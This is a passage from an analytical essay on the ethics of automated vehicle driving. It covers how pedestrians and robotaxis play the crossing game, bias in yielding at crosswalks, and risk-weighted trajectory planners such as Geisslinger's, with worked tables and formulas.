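Critics object that assertive driving burdens people who get nothing in return. When a Waymo takes a short gap, its passenger saves a few seconds and its owner can sell the next ride sooner, but an oncoming driver has to slow down. Schreiber, who was walking to the gym, did not choose to save anyone time. Bin-Nun and colleagues, who include employees of the driverless car developer Motional, note that traffic rules are often far more deferential to pedestrians and cyclists than drivers are in practice. Cars that followed the rules closely could therefore shift priority towards people on foot. "Driving like a human" is not a neutral aim if it means tuning cars to match local drivers, since that would make the existing priorities permanent.

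Conservative driving also imposes losses on people who did not agree to them. The three drivers behind a hesitant car did not agree to wait for its seven-second gap, and no setting leaves everyone where they would have been without the vehicle. This argument is sound when everyone loses only time, but it is weaker when one person's time is weighed against another's safety or peace of mind. Three drivers who each lose 10 seconds have not suffered the same kind of loss as a pedestrian who jumps back from a bumper. The case for assertiveness is therefore strongest in the left turn, where nearly everyone concerned is in a car and loses seconds. It is weakest at the blocked crosswalk, where the passenger gains 2.4 seconds and a pedestrian takes the risk.

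A second reply is that a vehicle can be assertive selectively. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that considers risk from every road user's point of view as well as the vehicle's own, because two people in the same encounter can face different risks. The planner drives assertively when the people around the vehicle can see it well. A pedestrian who has watched a car approach is less likely to be startled than one coming out from behind a van, so the planner saves time where doing so burdens others least. However, this approach relies on the vehicle correctly judging what other people can see.

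Bin-Nun and colleagues point out that software can vary driving style by place, so the same car could be more deferential, or more assertive, in streets full of pedestrians. They say this makes the choice of style more consequential, because developers might also tune it for business reasons. People in the industry have already suggested varying style by model. Mobileye's Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based their approach on explicit rules, yet Shalev-Shwartz told The Wall Street Journal that an automated sports car might drive more aggressively and a minivan might put the most emphasis on safety. Volvo told the same paper that its automated cars would drive calmly by design. These differences are a matter of taste for the buyer, but they would also affect how much room and time each car gave a pedestrian at the kerb.

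## Yielding to pedestrians who can anticipate the car

How much room a car gives pedestrians at the kerb affects what they do next. The planners described so far mostly treat pedestrians as hazards to predict, but pedestrians also anticipate what cars will do, and one who knows that a car will stop can make it stop by stepping into the road.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the crossing as a game of chicken. In the classic game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk without a signal, the driver and the pedestrian both want to go first but would much rather give way than collide. The table uses invented numbers to show how bad each of the four outcomes is.

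| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | pedestrian 0, car 1 | pedestrian 1,000, car 500 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian 1, car 1 | pedestrian 1, car 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one becomes normal on a street depends on what each side expects of the other.

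Let $p$ be the chance that the car fails to stop. The pedestrian's expected loss is then $1{,}000\,p$ from crossing and 1 from waiting, so crossing is better whenever $p$ is below 1 in 1,000. If one driver in 200 is drunk or looking at a phone, the expected loss from crossing is 5, so the pedestrian waits. This is roughly Millard-Ball's explanation of why pedestrians usually give way even where they have priority. If everyone knows that a car will always stop, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies and the expected loss from crossing is zero. Making an automated car look as if it might not stop would not deter pedestrians for long, because a pedestrian who tests one car learns how the whole fleet behaves.

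With the figure of 1,000, the pedestrian takes more risk than a careful person would. Someone who counted being hit as losing 40 years of life, and waiting as losing ten seconds, would cross only if the chance of being hit were below about one in 126 million, and nobody at a kerb can know that the chance is that low for any car. People plainly don't calculate this way, or they would hardly ever cross in front of traffic. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that people cross more readily as they come to trust the car.

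The prediction also holds only where the car has enough distance to brake, so a child who learned that these cars always stop would be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator.

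### Slower trips and different streets

Passengers would notice the change first. The formula for waiting at a left turn applies here, with pedestrians in place of oncoming cars. Suppose people arrive at random and each occupies the crossing for eight seconds. A car that always yields waits 12 seconds on average if somebody arrives every five seconds, and 99 seconds if somebody arrives every two. Strict yielding therefore causes little delay on a quiet street but can nearly close a busy one to cars.

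In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which summarizes the argument for planners, Millard-Ball expects cyclists to take the whole lane more confidently, and automated cars to cut in front of each other because each can predict that the other will brake. Some robotaxi passengers already report similar behavior. One in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that other cars dare to cut in because the robotaxi does not dare to compete.

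*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) reports that cut-ins with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision make up as many as 20.6 per cent of all cut-ins in Shanghai, and that cruise control systems usually have to yield to them. This shows that cars with cautious software lose their place in traffic, but not that drivers target them, since drivers can rarely tell whether the car beside them is using cruise control.

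Millard-Ball sees two ways for cities to respond. They could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing pavements and fining people who cross elsewhere. Or they could leave dense streets to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of the district, which would shift some trips from cars to walking and cycling. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomous vehicle is coming* (2019) objects that separating automated cars from everyone else would be enormously expensive and unpleasant. Separation would also remove much of the need for sophisticated cars, because a fenced road has few pedestrians to detect.

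### Whether people take advantage

Studies differ on whether pedestrians are more cautious around automated cars than around human-driven ones. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on convoys of automated lorries, summarises an Australian online survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. It also describes a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles in which 60 participants hesitated in front of the automated car and set off later. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) found pedestrians more cautious with automated vehicles in all but one of its survey scenarios.

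Part of the disagreement may come from people's beliefs about the risk. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes an experiment that compared crossings in front of a low-risk automated car and a riskier human-driven one. Participants crossed less cautiously in front of the automated car, and some said they crossed "without hesitation". The crossing game predicts this, but the experiment supplied the difference in risk, which people on a real street would have to discover for themselves.

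*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the game with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each walked across its path 20 times. At each step the vehicle chose between a slow and a fast speed. In the model behind it, each side becomes more likely to give way as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that neither does. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested encounters. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

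The participants behaved as if meeting the vehicle at the same spot were as bad as losing about 3 seconds, whereas a real collision should be as bad as losing millions of seconds. They had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and a passenger held a cut-off switch. Soni and Fox suggest that the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. All three emergency stops happened because participants were deliberately testing the person holding the switch, and they said they would have been less aggressive without it. This is a small but direct piece of evidence that some people are more aggressive when their safety is guaranteed.

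Recordings from real streets suggest the opposite. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares 411 near-conflicts involving an automated test car with 2,404 involving other cars, across six US cities. Its models suggest that pedestrians reacted sooner to the automated car, walked more slowly in front of it and gave way to it more often. However, the yielding result comes from encounters that the models generated, and the sample excludes crossings without a near-conflict. The test car also carried conspicuous sensors, and people may be wary of a strange-looking car even if they can't predict whether it will stop.

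Avignone and Bassani (2025) note that observations of pedestrians around automated vehicles on real streets remain scarce, so much of the other evidence is anecdotal. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a man who was filmed in September 2026 hiding behind a pole and jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stopped, and the man then tried again. A driver behind it was stuck until there was room to change lanes. A car that will not drive at people can also trap its passenger. Barmann (2026) recounts in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Sherman Watson sat in an immobilised Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed its windscreen.

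Today's driverless cars do not always stop for pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that drove past after he stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler took one step and then paused to see what the car would do, so the prediction may often have been right, even if the law entitled him to a stop. Millard-Ball's always-yielding car is therefore partly hypothetical. People do exploit a guaranteed stop when they believe in it and have a motive, but nobody has shown that they do so often enough to slow a city's traffic.

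### Threats, fines and pedestrian priority

A car could restore some doubt by occasionally not yielding. In the worked example, waiting would become the better choice for pedestrians if the car failed to stop for slightly more than one in every 1,000 people who step out. Soni and Fox's model relies on a small chance of this kind to make the car's threat credible. The threat has to be real, because people will eventually learn if a car that edges forward always brakes at the last moment.

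The World Economic Forum article accepts that fear would keep people cautious, but says it is hard to see how such a policy could be legally or morally acceptable. The objection is even more serious because the threat deters people who know how the cars behave and can weigh the odds. Those who would still step out and be hit are mostly small children, people who are drunk or distracted, and visitors who have never heard of the policy, none of whom was trying to exploit anyone. The punishment is also far too harsh, since no court would sentence someone to a broken leg for stepping out to save ten seconds.

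Soni and Fox argue that small, frequent penalties, such as the discomfort people feel when a vehicle comes very close, could replace the threat of a collision. This would be better than hitting people, but it would still mean frightening pedestrians on purpose, including those with the right of way, and a startled person can fall. A more defensible rule is that the car always brakes for anyone in its path but doesn't stop for everyone standing at the kerb. This rule doesn't deter people from stepping out, but it lets the car take its turn to go when people keep arriving.

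Fines at least fall on the person who misbehaved, and they suit someone who jumps in front of a Cybercab for fun. They don't suit people using a marked crosswalk, where US law gives pedestrians priority, although Millard-Ball says in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the authorities almost never enforce it. Someone who crosses there because the car will stop isn't exploiting anything, since the car only lets them use a right they already had.

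California cut back jaywalking enforcement in 2023, and flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, a blog post hostile to Waymo, says that legislators acted on data showing racial bias in police citations.

The remaining answer is to accept that pedestrians will go first. Huseyin (2016) reports in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* that Millard-Ball recommends street designs such as the Dutch *woonerf*, where cars and pedestrians share the same surface without clearly marked territory. This seems right on a crowded shopping street, where most people are already on foot and passengers lose only time. It works less well on a main road, where buses would have to stop too. Dropping passengers off at the edge of a district would also be hardest on those who cannot walk far, so a city that accepted pedestrian priority would need exceptions for them.

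### Which pedestrians cars stop for

A policy of yielding selectively must also be fair, and human drivers set a poor example. In the Portland experiment that Himmelreich cites, *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins sent three black and three white men to a marked mid-block crosswalk without a signal. According to their 2014 report on the experiment, all six were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same grey shirts and khaki trousers. Each walked up to the kerb when the first cars were about 90 metres away, faced the traffic and waited until a driver yielded.

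In the 88 crossings analysed, an average of 2.02 cars passed black pedestrians before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for white pedestrians. Black pedestrians waited an average of 9.79 seconds and white pedestrians 7.40 seconds. The first car stopped for 48.8 per cent of black pedestrians and 55.6 per cent of white pedestrians, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer in the share of pedestrians passed by two or more cars, which was 45.2 per cent for black pedestrians and 22.2 per cent for white pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the car in front when it fails to stop.

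With only six men at one crosswalk, a difference in how one or two of them stood or looked at drivers could account for part of the result. The experiment also measured courtesy, because Oregon drivers had no duty to stop until the pedestrian stepped off the kerb. But a planner also has to decide whether to stop for someone waiting at the kerb, and if it learns from recordings of human driving, it will learn human courtesy. If drivers in the recordings stopped less often for people who looked a certain way, a network that processes camera images can pick up the same pattern, even without a label for race.

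Predicting intent can also reproduce the bias. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signs such as forward motion, and that a car might not stop if adjacent cars don't yield. There may be a good safety reason for the second rule, since a single stopped car can tempt a pedestrian into the path of a car in the next lane. But at the Portland crosswalk, a car that copied its neighbours would have passed black pedestrians more often, even if its software could not detect race. Relying on forward motion has a similar weakness, because people used to being passed may hang back at the kerb, and a car that treats this as a lack of intent will pass them again. The same goes for anyone who is slow or nervous about traffic, including many older people.

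Goddard and colleagues suggest signals that pedestrians activate themselves, because a red light requires drivers to stop rather than leaving the choice to them. An automated car could follow the same principle by yielding to anyone within a fixed distance of a marked crosswalk. It would sometimes stop for someone who is only waiting for a friend, which would delay its passengers. A company that prefers to predict who will cross could repeat the Portland experiment with its own fleet, using far more than six pedestrians, and publish the waiting times.

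### Slowing down as a signal

Much of the trouble at a crosswalk comes from uncertainty about what the other party will do, and a car can reduce that uncertainty by braking early. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h is 30 metres from a crosswalk. If it brakes evenly from there, it stops after 7.2 seconds. If it waits until it is 15 metres away, it stops after 5.4 seconds but brakes twice as hard. Braking early takes 1.8 seconds longer, but it also shows the pedestrian 1.8 seconds sooner that the car is yielding. If the pedestrian sets off at once, the car may not have to stop at all, and the passenger could save time too.

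Slowing can also mislead pedestrians, because the car may be slowing for traffic ahead. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied cars that slowed for either reason, and tested a pulsing light band and flashing headlights as added signals. A light that signals yielding can be dangerous if people trust it more than the car's movement. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) investigated this in a simulator, where 60 people each made 50 crossings, including two trials in which the signal failed.

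*How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), published by the German science news service idw, describes trials that researchers from Chemnitz and Berlin ran with a real shuttle on a Chemnitz campus in July and August 2026. In one study, they varied the shuttle's speed and whether it appeared to be automated, human-driven or remotely operated. Participants felt slightly less safe and comfortable at higher speeds but rated the encounter as more efficient. How the shuttle appeared to be operated made no significant difference. In another study, the researchers varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially affected how people experienced the encounter.

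These results are preliminary and concern people's impressions, so they cannot show which braking style prevents the most injuries. They suggest that pedestrians respond more to how a vehicle moves than to who is driving it. This does not necessarily contradict Millard-Ball, since the participants had no reason to think that the vehicle was more likely to hit them in one mode than in another.

In late August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. A Waymo that had been waiting at the stop sign began to move into the junction. Fisher had to judge quickly what the car would do, and he rushed in front of it with the stroller. It stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Fisher thinks his daughter could easily have been killed, while Waymo told reporters that the car had detected them both and had already stopped before he stepped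 in (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler*).

Video might show whether the car was still moving, but it would not resolve the whole disagreement. A car pulling away at 10 km/h needs only about 2 metres to stop, so Waymo may be right that the child was never in danger, but Fisher could not know that. He noticed the car's display signalling that it would yield, but the car had started to move, and it is sensible for a parent to trust the movement over the display. Waiting until the family was clear of the crosswalk would have delayed the passenger by a few seconds. On a street that the city reserves for slow traffic, that delay seems worth accepting to avoid terrifying anyone, even if the risk of injury was close to zero.

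An empty Waymo in Denver stopped at a junction with no stop sign or marked crosswalk. Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross. A human driver then hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed it into the robotaxi, but nobody was seriously hurt. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and that one of them saw nobody crossing. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at junctions even without a marked crosswalk.

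The Waymo stopped, as the law requires, but many human drivers would have kept going, and the people behind it apparently expected it to do so too. As in the earlier example of a pedestrian at the kerb and a car following closely, stopping helped the pedestrian at some risk to the people behind. A planner that measures the distance to the car behind could yield whenever it can brake gradually and otherwise let the pedestrian wait for the next gap in traffic, as long as it still brakes for anyone who steps into the road.

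## Dividing risk among road users

When a car stops for a pedestrian, it shifts some danger from the pedestrian to the people behind the car. Many less obvious choices also shift danger between people. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists a car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Each choice carries a small chance of a crash with a particular person. When software makes these choices the same way on every trip, any imbalance in risk eventually leads to an imbalance in actual crashes.

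### Putting numbers on risk

This literature defines a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm to that person. If severity runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury), a one-in-a-million chance of harm with severity 0.5 is the same risk as a one-in-two-million chance of the worst injury. A planner can add these risks together, and can compare them with delay if someone has put both on the same scale.

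Goodall takes an example from a Google patent. An automated car is waiting behind a lorry that hides the traffic light, and it could see the light by moving into the left lane. The patent assigns each possible bad outcome a magnitude and a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so it adds 1 to the risk score for moving. The risk of a car hitting it from behind adds 3, a collision with an oncoming vehicle adds 2 and one with a large truck adds 0.5, for a total collision risk of 6.5. If the car was about to turn right at the light, being in the wrong lane adds another 50.

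Goodall notes that these numbers are only examples, and perhaps no car has ever used them. Still, they imply that a spoiled right turn matters nearly eight times as much as the four collision risks combined, and that 2,000 spoiled turns are as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off if asked directly. Because it is written in the table, people can object to it, which is part of Goodall's case for risk management. After a crash, investigators could trace the calculation, and someone could then adjust the values.

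In 2015 figures that Goodall quotes, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and saving an hour of travel time at $13.30, which makes preventing one death worth about 707,000 hours of travel time. In the earlier example of the blocked crosswalk, slowing down caused about 670,000 hours of delay per serious injury prevented, if it prevented one injury in a billion passes. By the department's values, slowing down would be just about worthwhile if all those injuries were fatal, but not if most were broken legs.

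Adding up risks in this way treats every life as equally valuable but ignores who benefits from the risk. Another Google patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the truck would be worse, so the automated car can lower the total risk by edging towards the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more of these crashes than truck drivers. Goodall objects that this transfers risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. Similarly, if automated cars kept a longer following distance behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, more of their collisions would involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

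Goodall concludes that a road user's exposure to risk should reflect their vulnerability, whether they took the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. Goodall also uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. When a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist, the passenger is exposed and benefits, the company benefits and decides, and the cyclist is exposed without benefiting or deciding.

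### Four ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose an automated car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road with some oncoming traffic. It can squeeze past within its own lane (path A), move out a little (B), straddle the centre line (C) or use the oncoming lane (D). Moving farther out reduces the risk to the cyclist but increases the passenger's risk of a head-on collision. The numbers below are invented and could stand for expected serious injuries per billion passes.

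| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

A planner that protects only its passenger picks A, while one that minimises total risk picks B. A planner that protects whoever is worst off picks C, because nobody's risk there exceeds 8. One that makes the risks equal also picks C, and a purely altruistic one picks D.

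Moving from A to B seems easy to defend, since the cyclist's risk falls by 3 units and the passenger's rises by only 2. Moving from B to C is harder to defend, because it lowers the cyclist's risk by 1 unit but raises the passenger's by 4, and a cyclist who cared at all about the passenger might not want that.

A planner could also favour the cyclist by multiplying their risk by some weight before adding the passenger's. It would choose A if the weight were below about 0.67, B if between 0.67 and 1.43, and D if higher. No weight leads to C, and neither does any social value orientation, for the same reason. A designer who wants C needs a separate term for how evenly the risk is spread.

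Goodall's criteria suggest a weight above 1, because the passenger chose the trip and gains time from the overtaking, while the cyclist gains nothing. But the risks in the table already reflect the cyclist's vulnerability, because severity is part of risk, and counting it again would need a further argument. Even a weight of 1.5, which may seem a modest correction for consent, moves the car from B all the way to D.

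The table also omits the people in the oncoming car, who didn't consent either. If one person in that car runs the same risk as the passenger, the totals become 16, 17, 24 and 30, and path A now has the lowest total. Under pure altruism, the automated vehicle would now take B, because the combined risk to the cyclist and the oncoming driver is lowest there. The choice of path therefore depends on who is counted as well as on the principle. The vehicle could also stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would only take longer.

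### A planner that combines several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) builds this kind of reasoning into a working motion planner. Its starting point is the worry that carmakers have an incentive to protect their passengers at other people's expense. The planner generates many possible paths, estimates every road user's risk on each, discards paths that are too risky if it can, and picks the best-scoring path from the rest. It then repeats the process from the vehicle's new position. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops the planner further. The version in the thesis plans two seconds ahead and recalculates ten times a second.

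A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner uses this spread and the sizes of the vehicles to calculate the probability that a given path for the automated vehicle leads to a collision at each moment. The calculation leaves out other sources of uncertainty, such as whether the sensors have located a cyclist correctly.

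Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a crash changes a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses $m$ and speeds $v$, colliding at an angle $\alpha$, the planner first finds $v_{rel}$, the speed at which they are moving relative to each other:

$$v_{rel}^2 = v_A^2 - 2\cos(\alpha)\, v_A v_B + v_B^2.$$

The crash changes the lighter party's speed more. For A, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{rel}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}.$$

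If a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change in speed into harm $H$:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{area}}}.$$

The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ come from the data, and $c_{area}$ reflects which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The result is the estimated probability of a serious injury or worse. The model uses a separate, steeper curve for people without a vehicle body around them. By design, it leaves out age, gender and property damage.

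For each road user, the planner multiplies collision probability by harm at each moment along a path and keeps the highest value. It doesn't add the values, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

The planner then checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. If some paths stay below the limit, it must choose among them by weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none do, it considers only risk. Geisslinger's thesis illustrates the limit with a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook. With a limit of $10^{-7}$, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about scooters. The limit works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, since a one-second plan was too short to assess the danger of overtaking.

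The cost of risk combines four ethical principles. In the thesis's version of the formula, with $N$ standing for the number of risks that the planner compares,

$$J_{risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{N} J_R.$$

- $J_B$ is the average of everyone's risk, so lowering it lowers the total. The researchers call this the Bayes principle.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and it represents equality.
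- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power that scales it down to match the other terms. It represents priority for the worst off and ignores how likely the harm is.
- $J_R$ adds up each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it, $r_i$, which runs from 0 to just below 1.

The responsibility term $r_i$ reduces how much a person's risk counts in the average. If someone's responsibility is 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the average but still counts fully under equality and priority for the worst off. The planner can assign responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, for having had room to avoid the collision, or for driving a heavy vehicle. Because $r_i$ stays below 1, the car never gains by increasing anyone's risk as a punishment.

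Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this term will also discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars that always stop, but it can deter only people who know about it. In the cyclist example, if the cyclist is riding outside a cycle lane and the planner halves the weight of their risk, the weighted totals become 8 for path A and 8.5 for path B. A planner that minimises the total would then pass closer to the cyclist because of a minor offence. The car can also misjudge responsibility. As the thesis points out, another driver may seem at fault when they are reacting to a vehicle that the automated car's sensors cannot detect.

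### Where the weights come from

The thesis uses simple choices involving two people to argue that no principle is adequate alone. Following equality alone would mean choosing certain infliction of the worst possible harm on both people over a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them. Minimising total risk would mean choosing a 50 per cent chance of the worst harm to one person over a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two. Giving priority to the worst off would mean choosing certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50 per cent chance of the worst harm to each person. This last choice is less absurd than the first, since many people would accept a certain moderate injury to avoid a 50 per cent chance of dying.

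The original planner weighted all the principles equally, but only as an example. For the thesis, Geisslinger set the weights with an online survey. Participants saw nine pairs of options, each giving two people different probabilities and severities of harm, and chose the option that better matched their moral views. They judged as outsiders and did not know which person they would be, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Geisslinger then calculated the weights that best fitted each participant's choices. Excluding those who clicked through too quickly left 247 people, many of them German and most of them men. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst off and 11.7 per cent for equality.

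These weights can change which path the car takes. If the greatest possible harm in the cyclist example is the same on all four paths, only total risk and equality affect the choice. The planner then chooses C with equal weights and B with the survey's weights. It chooses C only if equality has at least 0.3 times the weight of average risk, and in the survey equality has only about 0.22 times that weight.

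The three principles fitted 80.6 per cent of participants without contradiction, while random answers would do so only about 7 per cent of the time. Participants still disagreed widely about how to weight the principles, and Geisslinger accepts that an average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus. People who chose between 20 per cent and 80 per cent chances of injury in the survey also may not apply the same principles to risks of one in a million.

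### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some built to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. The thesis repeated the test with the survey's weights and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the harm from all the simulated crashes, where 1 is the greatest harm one person can suffer. Vulnerable road users are also included under "Everyone else".

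| What the planner minimised | Automated vehicle | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mix with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

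Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm, partly because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides. Switching to the mixed planner barely changed the total but cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50.

Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, but judging by the table, people in other vehicles bore more of it than the automated vehicle did. Subtracting vulnerable road users from "everyone else" gives the harm to these people, which rose by 1.07, from 3.16 under the selfish planner to 4.23 under the mixed one. The automated vehicle's harm rose by 0.51. The people in other vehicles didn't choose the policy and gained nothing from the automated car's trip.

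The mix of three principles hardly differed from minimising average risk alone. It did slightly better for vulnerable road users and slightly worse for everybody else, so these results give little reason to prefer three principles to one. Prioritising the worst off performed badly on its own. It caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, probably because it ignores how likely each injury is and so accepts a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one.

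There were so few crashes that small differences in the table may be due to chance. In the original test with equal weights, the highest risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, but crashes caused similar harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch between risk and harm partly to the small number of accidents and partly to unavoidable errors in the risk model.

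Adding a maximum acceptable risk to the mixed planner had a larger effect. A limit of $10^{-5}$ lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit ten times stricter lowered it only to 12.73. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and could not brake for the car, so the car could cause a collision by slowing down or stopping. For the same reason, neither test could examine the responsibility principle.

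The thesis also reports that the selfish and mixed planners usually chose paths so similar that an observer would hardly notice the difference. In a few scenarios, however, different principles favoured paths that were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator could learn more about a company's priorities from a few such scenarios than from many hours of ordinary driving.

### The dispute over combining principles

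Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner in their comment *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that some of the principles have been taken out of context and that they can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Priority for the worst off is plausibly a principle taken out of context. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life. The planner applies it to the worst injury that might result from the next two seconds of driving, however unlikely. Accepting the principle for institutions does not commit anyone to choosing a lane position by its most severe conceivable crash.

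The principles conflict, as the cyclist example shows, but that alone doesn't make it wrong to combine them. People often weigh fairness against total benefit, for instance when they allocate donated organs. It is harder to justify the particular weights given to inequality and total risk. A weighted sum gives an answer whatever the weights are, so the answer is no evidence that the weights are right, and a survey shows only what its participants prefer.

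Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The thesis, submitted a few months after the comment, treats the conflicts between principles as a reason to combine them, since each leads to unacceptable choices if nothing limits it. It also argues that philosophers look for consistent theories while engineers try to improve on existing technology, and presents the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable defence against the demand for a perfect theory, but a weaker one against the charge that a particular term does harm. In the thesis's own simulations, priority for the worst off, as the planner defines it, did a lot of harm.

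### Whose estimate of the risk

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Tolksdorf and colleagues, raises a different objection, arguing that existing planners estimate every risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through that driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car assigns the manoeuvre a low risk because it has its own planned path and a measurement of the gap, but the other driver sees a car appear without warning.

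They attribute this asymmetry to two sources, that the same crash can injure one side more than the other and that one side may be less certain about what the other will do. Their criticism that Geisslinger's planner ignores both seems only half right. The planner does assign the two sides different harms, based on their masses and whether a vehicle body surrounds them, but it doesn't estimate how well a cyclist or another driver can predict the automated car.

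Their own planner calculates each risk twice. In the formulas below, $R^{e \leftarrow o}$ is the risk of a collision with road user $o$ from the automated vehicle's perspective, and $R^{o \leftarrow e}$ is the risk of the same collision from that road user's perspective. The egoistic cost $J_e$ uses only the vehicle's perspective, the altruistic cost $J_a$ uses only the others', and the collective cost $J_c$ is the average of the two:

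$$J_e = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o=1}^{N} \gamma_n R_n^{e \leftarrow o}, \qquad J_a = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o=1}^{N} \gamma_n R_n^{o \leftarrow e}, \qquad J_c = \frac{J_e + J_a}{2}.$$

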